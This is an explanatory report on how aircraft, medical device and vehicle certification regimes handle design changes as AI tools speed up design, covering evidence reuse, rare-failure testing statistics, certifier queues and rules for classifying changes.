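# Product certification when AI changes designs faster than they can be validated

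## What a product certificate covers and why design changes matter

Product certification establishes that a product's design meets safety rules, usually before anyone may sell it. Medical devices, aircraft and cars all go through some version of it. The certifier, meaning whoever judges the design, may be a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a testing organisation designated by a European government, a national vehicle authority, or in some cases a unit inside the manufacturer that acts for the regulator.

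Products keep changing after approval. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* attributes the frequent modification of medical devices to supply chain shifts, steady process improvement and new technology. Design churn is a long run of such changes to an approved product, and AI tools speed it up. A generative design program can propose fifty lighter versions of a bracket overnight, while the fatigue test for one of them may take weeks.

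### One version, and the evidence for it

A certificate for an airliner or an insulin pump covers one exact version, the approved design, rather than every version sold under the same name. Certifiers compare each later version against that design.

The US aircraft rules give the fullest account of what a certificate covers. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), describes the "type design" as the drawings and specifications that define the product; the dimensions, materials and processes that give it its strength; the airworthiness limitations that bind whoever maintains it; and any other data needed to judge later products of the same type "by comparison". The British equivalent, the Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.31 Type design*, is nearly identical but adds methods of manufacture and assembly. Under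 section 21.41 of the US rules, a type certificate includes the type design along with the operating limitations and the list of regulations with which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recorded compliance.

EU medical device law, published on EUR-Lex, also ties certificates to specific designs. For the highest-risk devices, the certificate must contain the data needed to identify the approved design. Auditors take samples from the factory or the market, and if a sample does not match that design, they must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

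An applicant for a US type certificate submits the design together with test reports and computations. The FAA must find that the product meets the requirements, or makes up for any shortfall in an equivalent way, and, for an aircraft, that no feature makes it unsafe. This evidence applies only to the version of the design it was produced for. Under Section 21.33 of the eCFR, once an applicant has shown that the aircraft matches its drawings and specifications, nobody may alter it before the FAA's own tests unless the FAA agrees.

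A design change can invalidate some of the existing evidence while leaving the rest valid. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the metal bracket that holds a hydraulic line inside a wing with one that weighs 30 percent less. The strength test on the old bracket proves nothing about the new one, but the fire test on the hydraulic fluid is still valid. Someone has to decide whether the vibration survey of the line still applies, because a lighter bracket may be more flexible and may let the line shake where it didn't before.

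A design change's affected area is the parts and functions whose earlier evidence the change may have invalidated. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, anyone making a major change to an aircraft must show that "the change and areas affected by the change" comply with the rules. The earlier evidence still applies to the rest of the aircraft, unless the change is so extensive that the FAA requires a substantially complete investigation. In that case, the applicant needs a new certificate.

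The EU device rules also let a manufacturer carry evidence over, but if it has run no new tests, its file must explain why. The EUR-Lex text gives the example of a manufacturer that already tested identical materials for compatibility with the body when it used them in an earlier version of the device. That is a good reason, but the manufacturer could be wrong to rely on it if, for instance, it overlooked a new cleaning step that leaves a residue on those materials. Carried-over evidence is only as sound as the judgement that the change did not affect it. When there are hundreds of changes, much of the difficulty lies in who makes those judgements and how carefully.

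### Verification and validation

Certifiers ask for evidence from verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and from validation, which checks that a product built to that specification is safe and works in real use.

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, shows the difference between verification and validation. Suppose the specification calls for a flow within 5 percent of the setting. To verify this, an engineer runs the pump into a beaker on a scale for a day and calculates the flow from the weight. To validate the pump, the manufacturer has nurses use it on a real or mocked-up ward, with real prescriptions and background alarms. If the keypad makes it easy to enter 50 instead of 5.0, the pump will accurately deliver ten times the intended rate. It passes verification but fails validation, because the mistake is in the specification.

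A design change can invalidate one kind of evidence without affecting the other. After retuning the motor, an engineer has to measure the flow rate with the beaker again, which might take a day. Rearranging the screen doesn't change the flow rate, but it requires recruiting nurses for another round of testing.

Under EU law, the manufacturer's file must contain the results and critical analyses of both kinds of test. For software, according to the EUR-Lex text, the file should summarise testing done before final release, both in-house and in a simulated or actual user environment, and must address every hardware configuration and operating system the manufacturer names. Changing one line of code can therefore mean repeating tests across all of those configurations and operating systems.

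### Three regimes

Medical devices have three main routes to the US market. Most devices that need review take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* explains that the manufacturer demonstrates that its device is as safe and effective as, or "substantially equivalent" to, one already legally on the market, called the predicate. According to FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*, the average submission is about 35 pages long and most devices cleared this way need no clinical data. A novel device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it goes through De Novo classification, after which it can serve as a predicate for others, according to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. Class III devices, which include those that sustain life, generally need premarket approval, which FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as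 the most stringent type of application. The manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than show that it is equivalent to an older one.

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers all 952 entries in the FDA's database of AI-enabled devices as of November 2024. The median review took 134 days for the 925 devices cleared by 510(k), 264 days for the 23 De Novo grants and 349 days for the 4 premarket approvals, although individual 510(k) reviews ranged from 7 to 722 days. Three quarters of the devices were for radiology, so the figures are a poor guide to products such as hip implants, but they give a sense of how long a manufacturer waits when a change needs FDA review. The 510(k) has no amendment procedure, so the FDA requires a new one, though sometimes a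 shorter one, for any modification that falls outside the existing clearance.

The EU leaves the assessment of medical devices to notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state designates to assess products before they reach the market, according to the European Commission's *Notified bodies*. There were 51 of them for devices as of October 2025, MedTech Dive reported, after early worries that there were too few. For class III devices and certain class IIb implants, the notified body examines the technical file of each device. For most other medium-risk devices, it audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads a representative sample of files. If a change to an individually assessed device could affect its safety or performance, the notified body must approve it, either through a supplement to the certificate or after a new assessment. The Commission proposed amendments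 to these rules in December 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on the simplification in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and a separate airworthiness certificate confirms that each individual aircraft conforms to that design and is in a condition for safe operation. Anyone may apply to modify a certified type, including companies that had no part in designing it, such as a firm that fits satellite antennas to another company's airliners. Under eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, an outsider who makes a major change that doesn't require a new type certificate must obtain a supplemental one, while the original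 manufacturer may either do the same or amend its own certificate. A supplemental certificate legally consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the existing type certificate. The new approval therefore relies on what the FAA's engineers established when they approved the original design, which for some airliners was decades ago.

Countries differ in whether a car needs approval before sale. In Europe and in many countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs type approval first. UN regulations cover particular systems, such as brakes or lighting, and countries that apply a given regulation accept one another's approvals under it. The EU also requires approval of the whole vehicle. One national authority grants this approval, which is valid across the Union, and the manufacturer then declares that each car matches the approved type. In the US, a new model needs a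 federal emissions certificate before sale, but nobody approves its safety in advance. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars and tests some of them, investigates defects, and can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense. An American carmaker can therefore change a brake part and ship it immediately, at its own risk, while a European one must first work out whether the change affects anything the approval covers.

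Software has moved type approval partly away from testing designs. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guidance page from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates as audit-based. Manufacturers submit their management systems for assessment, and the agency interviews the people involved. In the EU, Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new whole-vehicle approvals where the manufacturer sends out updates that affect type-approved characteristics after a car is on the road.

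### AI as designer and AI as component

Talk of AI in regulated products tends to run together two situations that have little in common.

AI acts as designer when a tool proposes the shape of a bracket, lays out the channels of a pump, or writes the pump's control code. The customer receives an ordinary product, such as a piece of titanium or a fixed program, without the AI tool. AI is a component when a trained model ships inside the product, such as software that flags a suspected stroke on a brain scan, and the manufacturer later retrains the model or lets it keep learning. Zapotoczny and colleagues describe the regulatory concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed.

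Rules written specifically for AI mostly cover AI that is part of a product, rather than AI used to design one. The FDA's database lists devices with AI in them, so a knee implant would not be listed merely because a model optimised its geometry. The agency's action plan for machine-learning software introduced the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer get certain future updates approved along with the device. The EU's AI Act likewise regulates AI systems, including safety components of medical devices, but its list of high-risk uses does not include engineering design tools.

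When AI is used only to design a product, changes to that product fall under the ordinary rules, which classify changes by their effect. Under the eCFR rules, a change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major, apart from some special treatment of noise and emissions. The FDA's examples of software modifications that may need a new 510(k) concern new risks, altered risk controls and clinical performance. None of these provisions mentions who or what designed the change. No provision here explicitly makes AI authorship irrelevant, but because the tests depend on a change's effect, the same bracket would fall into the same category whether a generative program or an experienced engineer designed it.

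Who designed a part seems mostly irrelevant to certification, since a strength test gives the same result whoever drew it. But authorship might matter in a couple of cases. EU device files must contain enough information for a reader to understand the design stages, and must describe how the manufacturer developed its software, so a certifier could reasonably ask what the AI tool did and who checked it. The FAA requires anyone seeking approval of a major change to submit a statement certifying compliance. An applicant can make that statement about a design whose reasoning nobody in the company could reconstruct, and it is unclear how much assurance the statement would then provide.

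The two situations can overlap, as when an AI coding tool rewrites the software around a diagnostic model, but they cause different problems. When AI is a component, it is hard to know what the product will do after an update, whereas an AI designer may make changes that are each easy to understand but too numerous. The median 510(k) takes 134 days, so a team that finished one reviewable change a week would have about nineteen more waiting by the time the FDA cleared the first. Most changes never go to the FDA. It relies on manufacturers' own quality systems for many of them, and even a "bug fix" or a "tweak" counts as a design change under those requirements. The backlog then builds up inside the company, with whoever has to decide whether a change is harmless.

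Certifiers already cope with frequent design changes in several ways. They sort changes so that small ones skip review, limit new tests to the affected area, approve some changes in advance, accept simulation in place of physical tests, approve the manufacturer's procedures, and monitor products after release. Which of these methods could handle ten or a hundred times as many changes, and how much real scrutiny of each change would certifiers have to give up?

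## Why testing takes longer than designing

AI speeds up design, so certifiers may face many more design changes. The reported speedup varies greatly with the task and with who measured it.

### How much faster design has become

The largest reported speedups come from simulation. To find out how air flows around a car, engineers normally have a computer solve the equations of fluid motion. A surrogate is an AI model that learns to predict the answer directly. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *AI for Aerospace* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, describes one from a small British company called BeyondMath. In a case study on car aerodynamics, it simulated the full flow in 1.5 minutes, 960 times faster than the usual method, which took 24 hours on a 720-core computer. The two results were within 2 percent of each other.

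This is a vendor's number, and the baseline matters a lot. A researcher who compared AI simulation methods with the best conventional solvers writes in Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* that the AI advantage usually disappeared. An engineering team would want to know how long the fastest conventional program takes to get within 2 percent, which the running time of one very detailed simulation doesn't show. Engineers who use BeyondMath's tool still use conventional simulation to check the designs they pick.

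A trial on a real aircraft part gave a smaller and more believable figure. CloudNC's software writes the programs that milling machines follow, a job that can take an aerospace firm more than 60 hours for one part. For a GKN Aerospace part, it produced a program of the required quality in half the usual time. This is an early result from one part, and it concerns manufacturing more than design, although the British definition of an aircraft's type design includes manufacturing methods. The institute calls AI "yet to be proven in full-scale implementation".

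Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as having transformed coding over the past year. A September 2026 article in Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), opens with "We can now generate software faster than we can believe it." These are confident judgements by people close to the work, not measurements.

Better counts exist for something slightly different, the discovery of flaws in software already in use. Researchers log publicly disclosed flaws in a shared catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Google's own tally rose from 5,045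 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026). How much of this is due to AI is less certain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck estimates that AI-assisted searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". VulnCheck traces only 442 of the year's entries to Anthropic's flaw-hunting programme, Glasswing, and the rest come from many other researchers and companies.

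Finding a software flaw usually forces someone to design a fix, and the fix changes every approved product that contains the software. The manufacturer has to test the patch whether or not a certifier must approve it. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, cites figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit, showing that Microsoft released about 100 fixes a month before June 2026, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. A hospital pump or an infotainment system that runs on a commercial operating system inherits some share of those fixes, though none of these tallies separates out regulated products.

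Most of the flaws seem to do no harm. Attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 when Microsoft released the October fixes, and according to VulnCheck, the share that attackers ever exploit has held steady at about 1.4 percent. Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. That may be right, but AI tools are writing a lot of new code in the meantime.

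Manufacturers can't safely delay patches, either. Google's researchers think attackers may now find it easier to have a language model compare a patched program with the old version, work out what the patch fixed, and attack users who haven't installed it. Spending six months validating a security patch could therefore leave users exposed for that long. But rushing can also cause harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links a run of outages in November 2026, at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase among others, to rushed patching. A cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause, but the explanation is plausible because bad updates can break working systems.

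### Where the time goes instead

The best survey evidence on what happens when thinking gets faster and testing doesn't comes from science rather than engineering. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, to stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

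Checking AI output also takes up some of the time AI saves. In Peter Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), Codreanu says that 89 percent of people who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. These figures are self-reported by online panels, which Hall notes may overrepresent keen AI users, and the respondents were not certification engineers. Still, an aircraft company that can design fifty brackets overnight has much the same checking problem as a laboratory with fifty new hypotheses.

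In mathematics, computers can check a formal proof step by step. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes much of AI's rapid progress in theoretical computer science to how easy this checking is. The paper predicts that other fields will speed up only as far as they can remove their own validation bottlenecks. No comparable check exists for a physical product such as a heart valve.

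Speeding up design shortens a project only slightly when design is a small part of it. If a stage takes a fraction f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the project's duration falls by a fraction f(1 − 1/s). Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), gives the example of a stage that takes up 5 percent of a project. Making it 100 times faster saves less than 5 percent overall. If a bracket takes two weeks to design, ten to test and four to review, making design 100 times faster cuts the total from sixteen weeks to about fourteen. The same engineer could then design a hundred brackets in two weeks, but each would still need ten weeks of testing.

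Spending money on testing can make it faster. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs with AI. The company got its speed largely by building rapid synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing around that module, and this worked for one kind of experiment. James Zou of Stanford, who has built automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that real-world automation remains mostly limited to some chemistry. He added that animal work is much harder and that automated labs can be prohibitively expensive.

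Certification relies on the kinds of test that are hardest to speed up. A fatigue test loads a part repeatedly until it cracks or survives the required number of cycles. At ten cycles a second, ten million cycles take eleven and a half days, and running the machine faster heats some materials enough to spoil the result. Tests on a full airframe run far more slowly. To test ageing, laboratories often assume that plastics age twice as fast for every 10 degrees Celsius increase in temperature, so they can simulate two years on a shelf by storing the product 30 degrees warmer for three months. At much higher temperatures, the plastic may break down in ways it never would on the shelf.

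A clinical study of whether a hip implant loosens within five years has to follow patients for five years. Enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. *Agentic Economies* suggests that AI might help find suitable patients faster, which would shorten recruitment but not the follow-up. A crash test takes a fraction of a second, but someone has to build the car first and can't reuse it afterwards. Flight tests need an aircraft, a crew and sometimes particular weather. After any of these tests, a reviewer has to read the results.

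The article in Aerospace America describes the same mismatch using three clocks. On the development clock, generative AI increases the volume of code, tests and documents that people must review and defend before release. The decision clock runs while the product operates. If an aircraft carries a learned model that engineers can't fully verify, an independent monitor can check each output before it affects the aircraft and switch to a safe fallback if the check fails. A perception system may allow only milliseconds for this. The learning clock runs after release, as operators come across failures that tests and simulations missed. Each company sees only a fraction of those failures, so the article calls for protected sharing of them across the industry. Generative AI has sped up production on the development clock, but it hasn't given monitors more time to check outputs or made rare failures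 turn up sooner.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Testing for rare failures takes a long time even when each test is quick, because the evidence is an enormous number of hours without a failure.

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If testers see no failures in n hours, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p only if a system failing at rate p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives n = 2.996/p, so they need about 3/p hours of testing without a failure.

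The best-known target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing that a design meets it takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. The target isn't excessive. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that it still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that a critical system is usually one of many on board. They also note that the official figure leaves out software faults.

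Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. A program is either right or wrong for each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, so the errors do too. For a target of a one in a billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours, testers running one copy of the system should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they should expect to wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

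The 1993 paper also considers speeding up the tests. Expected test time depends on how many inputs the system handles per hour and how long each takes to test, so a system that received one input a month could in theory pass in 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves much less room to speed up testing. The tester also has to work out whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Running thousands of simulated copies is much cheaper now than in 1993, but the evidence is only as good as the simulator.

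Cars are easier to test than aircraft because people accept far more deaths on the road than in the air. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. The table applies the same calculation to a few targets.

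| What the test must show | Failure-free exposure needed | Time for 100 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | about 3,400 years |
| Under 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years at 25 mph |
| Under 77 reported road injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | about 65 days at 25 mph |

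Test-driving can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries before a car goes on sale, but very little about deaths. These figures are also best cases, since a single failure increases the miles required. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, and testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Their figure of 12.5 years for 275 million miles assumes a fleet of 100 cars. A company with 3,000 cars on the same schedule would cover that distance in five months, but a fleet that large is normally already in service, carrying passengers on roads shared with other people.

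### What a change does to the evidence

These figures assume that the product doesn't change during the test. Suppose instead that the 100 test cars get new driving software every two weeks, so each version covers 840,000 miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of about 357 deaths per 100 million miles for that version, which is more than 300 times the human rate. After 12.5 years the fleet has driven its 275 million miles, but each version has driven less than a third of a percent of them.

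A manufacturer that updates its product every fortnight reuses the earlier evidence, arguing that most of it still applies because the update was small or fixed a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini are wary of this argument for software, since an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and they regard the possible damage from a bad fix as unbounded. They see only one way to gain confidence in a fix, which is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

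Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew about 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

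A fair objection to the calculation is that it assumes testers know nothing about the product except how long it has run. A December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raises this objection against Kalra and Paddock. Since nobody would develop a car without taking abundant precautions, the writer and colleagues instead ask how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence the developer already had.

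Littlewood and Strigini worked through a similar idea in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which combine prior belief with new evidence. For an observer with no prior belief, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of surviving a thousand more is therefore 50%. A strong prior belief can raise that estimate, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on the belief. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants a median of a million hours before failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million beforehand. A good track record also gives limited support. If a company's development method has met its target in all n past projects, an assessor who started with no opinion should put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2).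 Ten successes out of ten still leave a one in twelve chance of failure.

Prior confidence is a good reason to do less testing on a new car that engineers have spent years analysing. It is a weaker reason for the four-hundredth update, because most of the confidence in that version rests on the assumption that the update did no harm, which is what the certifier is trying to find out.

### The queue at the certifier

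Even when each change needs only a modest amount of work, a limited number of people and test rigs have to do it, so changes can end up waiting. Suppose a certifier can finish 40 changes a year, or about one every nine days. Changes arrive at random, the certifier handles them in order, and a few take much longer than the rest. The standard result for such a queue is that the average time from arrival to decision, in years, is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in changes per year.

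If a certifier can process 40 design changes a year, the average delay is 1.5 months when 32 arrive annually and six months when 38 arrive. A 19 percent increase in changes quadruples the delay, even though the certifier still has slightly more capacity than it needs. At 60 changes a year, the backlog grows by 20 files annually, and after three years a new file waits 18 months before anyone opens it.

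Real certifiers are more complicated than this model. If every review took the same time, the six-month turnaround at 38 arrivals a year would fall to a little over three months. A large agency with many reviewers working in parallel can run closer to full capacity before delays climb. At 60 arrivals a year, the backlog would grow in either case because there is more work than capacity. If Talos is right that the wave of security flaws will pass, and a certifier gets 60 changes for one year before returning to 32, it would clear the extra 20 files at about eight a year, which would take two and a half years.

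When a certifier can't keep up with design changes, hiring more staff is slow. The other options are to send the certifier fewer changes, make the evidence for each change easier to produce, or review each change less closely.

Sending fewer changes means deciding that some don't need review, or bundling several into one submission. Diverting 28 of the 60 changes from review would bring the wait back to 1.5 months, provided that whoever sorts them rarely misjudges one. Submitting the 60 changes in pairs would make 30 submissions, but if a pair takes one and a half times as long to review as a single change, the certifier can finish only about 27 pairs a year and still falls behind. A failure in a bundle is also harder to trace to its cause.

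Producing evidence faster helps until the number of changes grows again. If better tools halve the time each change takes, capacity doubles to 80 changes a year, and the average wait is about 18 days when 60 changes arrive a year. When 76 arrive, the wait is back up to three months. Google's count of disclosed software flaws doubled in seven months, so one doubling of capacity may not be enough for long.

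A certifier who spends half as long on each file also doubles capacity to 80, and the waiting times are the same. Nobody could tell from the queue which of the two had happened. The difference would eventually show up as accidents, but the failures certifiers care most about are so rare that, by the 3/p rule, years could pass first. During that time, the shorter queue would look like an improvement.

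## Deciding which changes need new approval

Keeping small changes out of a certifier's queue is one way to shorten it. The rules for aircraft, medical devices and cars separate changes that need new approval from changes the manufacturer can make on its own. The manufacturer usually decides which kind a change is, so a company whose AI tools produce ten times as many changes has ten times as many of these decisions to make.

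### Major and minor changes to aircraft

In the US, the company that holds an aircraft's type certificate classifies each of its own changes as major or minor. A minor change is one with no appreciable effect on airworthiness. For a major change, the company must give the FAA its data and show how the design complies. For a minor change, federal regulations (eCFR) let the company use any approval method the FAA accepts before it sends the agency any data. Minor changes still have to meet the airworthiness requirements, so the classification mostly determines who checks the change and when.

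The EU test is almost the same but adds noise, fuel venting, exhaust emissions and operational suitability data, such as pilot training requirements, according to the wording quoted by the training company Sassofia (2022). Companies that hold a full design approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can classify changes themselves. EASA expects companies working under its alternative procedures to document each classification and have the agency approve it. Anyone in doubt should consult the agency, according to EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*.

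UK CAA's *GM 21.A.91 Classification of changes to a type certificate (TC)* makes "appreciable effect" more concrete. A change is major if it affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, or if an airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition) requires it. A company that had already approved the same change as minor before the directive need not reclassify it, though the authority may reopen the matter.

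US policy became stricter after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot command. A House of Representatives report criticised Boeing for not classifying MCAS as safety-critical, which may have led to too little FAA oversight, according to AviTrader's *FAA implements stricter aircraft certification policy following Boeing 737 MAX crashes*. The House report also faulted the FAA's oversight.

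In 2020 Congress required manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. As Shepardson reported for Reuters, the FAA then adopted a policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*. Under this policy, a change that would materially alter the information cannot be classified as minor. The information covers autopilots, systems that change the flight path without a pilot's command, and any failure the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. Changes to an analysis also count, so a company that recalculates the effects of a failure may have a major change even if it altered no parts.

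The policy applies only to large transport aeroplanes, and the manufacturer still decides whether a change "materially" alters the information. The policy would probably have covered MCAS, which moved the controls by itself. It is less effective when the manufacturer has failed to recognise that a change is dangerous.

### The letter to file and the new 510(k)

A US device that reached the market through a 510(k) needs a new one if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if its intended use changes in a major way. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) gives manufacturers flowcharts for making this decision.

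If the manufacturer intends the change to make the device significantly safer or more effective, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it works through separate charts for labelling, engineering and materials. Changing the energy source or the way the user controls the device usually leads to a new 510(k). For other engineering changes, the manufacturer assesses whether the change creates a new risk or significantly alters an existing one, and whether it needs clinical data to find out.

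If none of the answers indicates that a new 510(k) is needed, the manufacturer runs its usual verification and validation tests. If a result is unexpected, the manufacturer reconsiders the decision. A change that requires a new kind of test or new acceptance criteria also points to a new 510(k). If testing raises none of these issues, the manufacturer records its reasoning in a "letter to file". It keeps the letter and does not send it to the FDA, although an inspector can ask for it later.

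The FDA's worked examples show that the size of a change matters less than its effect on how the device works. A urinary catheter a few millimetres longer than any cleared version needs only a letter to file. A bile-duct stent with thicker wire needs a new 510(k), even though the manufacturer thickened the wire to prevent fractures, because wire thickness is critical to the stent's performance.

Devices with premarket approval have a lower threshold. The manufacturer needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant. US regulations provide several grades of review for these supplements.

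| Route | Typical change | When the manufacturer may sell the changed device |
|---|---|---|
| Panel-track supplement | Substantial design change or new use that needs substantial clinical data | After approval |
| 180-day supplement | Significant change to design, materials, software or labelling | After approval |
| Real-time supplement | Minor change that the FDA agrees to review in a meeting or call | After approval |
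| Special supplement | Labelling or quality-control change that makes the device safer | Once the FDA acknowledges receiving it |
| 30-day notice | Change to a manufacturing method | After 30 days, unless the FDA objects |
| Periodic report | Change that does not affect safety or effectiveness | Immediately |

Under these grades, the FDA gets some information about changes at every level, including those in the periodic report. The 510(k) route has no equivalent report, so the FDA may never learn of a small change to a device on that route.

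### "Significant change" in the EU

In EU device law, the phrase "significant change" mainly concerns older devices. Devices with certificates under the previous law may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. After a significant change, the device needs a certificate under the current regulation. EU guidance includes flowcharts, similar to the FDA's, for deciding whether a change is significant. High-risk devices with a current certificate remain subject to the ordinary test of safety and performance.

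A manufacturer of an older device has a strong reason to call a change insignificant, because a significant change requires a full new certification. It also has a reason to leave out useful improvements.

### Revisions and extensions for cars

European car approval gives the sorting to the certifier. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a manufacturer must tell the authority that approved a vehicle, without delay, about any change to the particulars in the information package, which is the file of documents and test reports behind the approval. The authority then chooses among three outcomes:

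- A revision, if the vehicle still complies and nobody needs to repeat a test or inspection. The authority reissues the affected pages with the change marked.
- An extension, if the change needs more tests, alters information on the certificate itself, or comes with new rules that now apply to the vehicle. The authority issues an updated certificate with the next extension number and the reason for it.
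- A new type approval, if an extension cannot cover the change.

The duty to report covers only changes to what the package records. The manufacturer therefore influences which changes the authority hears about, though it doesn't decide how serious a recorded change is. A more detailed original package lets the authority follow more of the later design.

### Security patches

Most routine security patches for US medical devices are documented in a letter to file. In its guidance on software changes, the FDA first asks whether a change is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other impact on the software or device. If so, a new 510(k) is unlikely to be necessary, but the manufacturer must do enough analysis and testing to confirm that safety and effectiveness are unaffected. The FDA takes a similar approach to changes that only restore a device to its cleared specification.

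It is difficult to establish that a patch has no other impact. The FDA gives the example of an operating system upgrade that unexpectedly affects device drivers or the device's own code. When a patch has side effects, the manufacturer has to continue to the questions about risk. Because software faults are systematic, the manufacturer may be unable to estimate how likely they are to cause harm. If so, the agency tells it to judge the risk by severity alone. A patch with a small side effect on a pump's dosing code could therefore need a new 510(k).

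The FDA reviews how patches reach a device. Its current cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers describe the whole route in their original submission, for example from an update server to the clinic machine that programs a heart implant. When a change needs a new submission anyway, the FDA separates changes that may affect cybersecurity from those unlikely to. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives changes to authentication as an example of the first group.

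The test that sorts aircraft changes into major and minor has no comparable exemption. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2020/006/R* (2020) added information security to the examples of major changes, out of concern that a change might allow unauthorized access to the aircraft's systems. For cars, Regulation 2018/858 does not require manufacturers to report a patch that leaves the information package unchanged, although UN Regulation 156 covers how they manage software updates.

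Exempting patches avoids dangerous delays, but it relies heavily on how manufacturers interpret the word "solely". If even one percent of Microsoft's October 2026 fixes had applied to a hospital pump, its manufacturer would have had to judge about 14 patches that month, and nobody outside the company would have reviewed those judgements.

### The same bracket in three products

Suppose an AI tool redesigns a load-bearing bracket so that it weighs 30 percent less, with the same bolt holes.

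The classification of a redesigned aircraft bracket depends more on what the bracket holds than on the weight it saves. If it holds the actuator that moves a control surface, its failure could be catastrophic, so the change is major. If it supports a cabin partition, the company might conclude that the new shape has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's strength and approve the change as minor. The FAA could then learn of the change through an audit or an accident.

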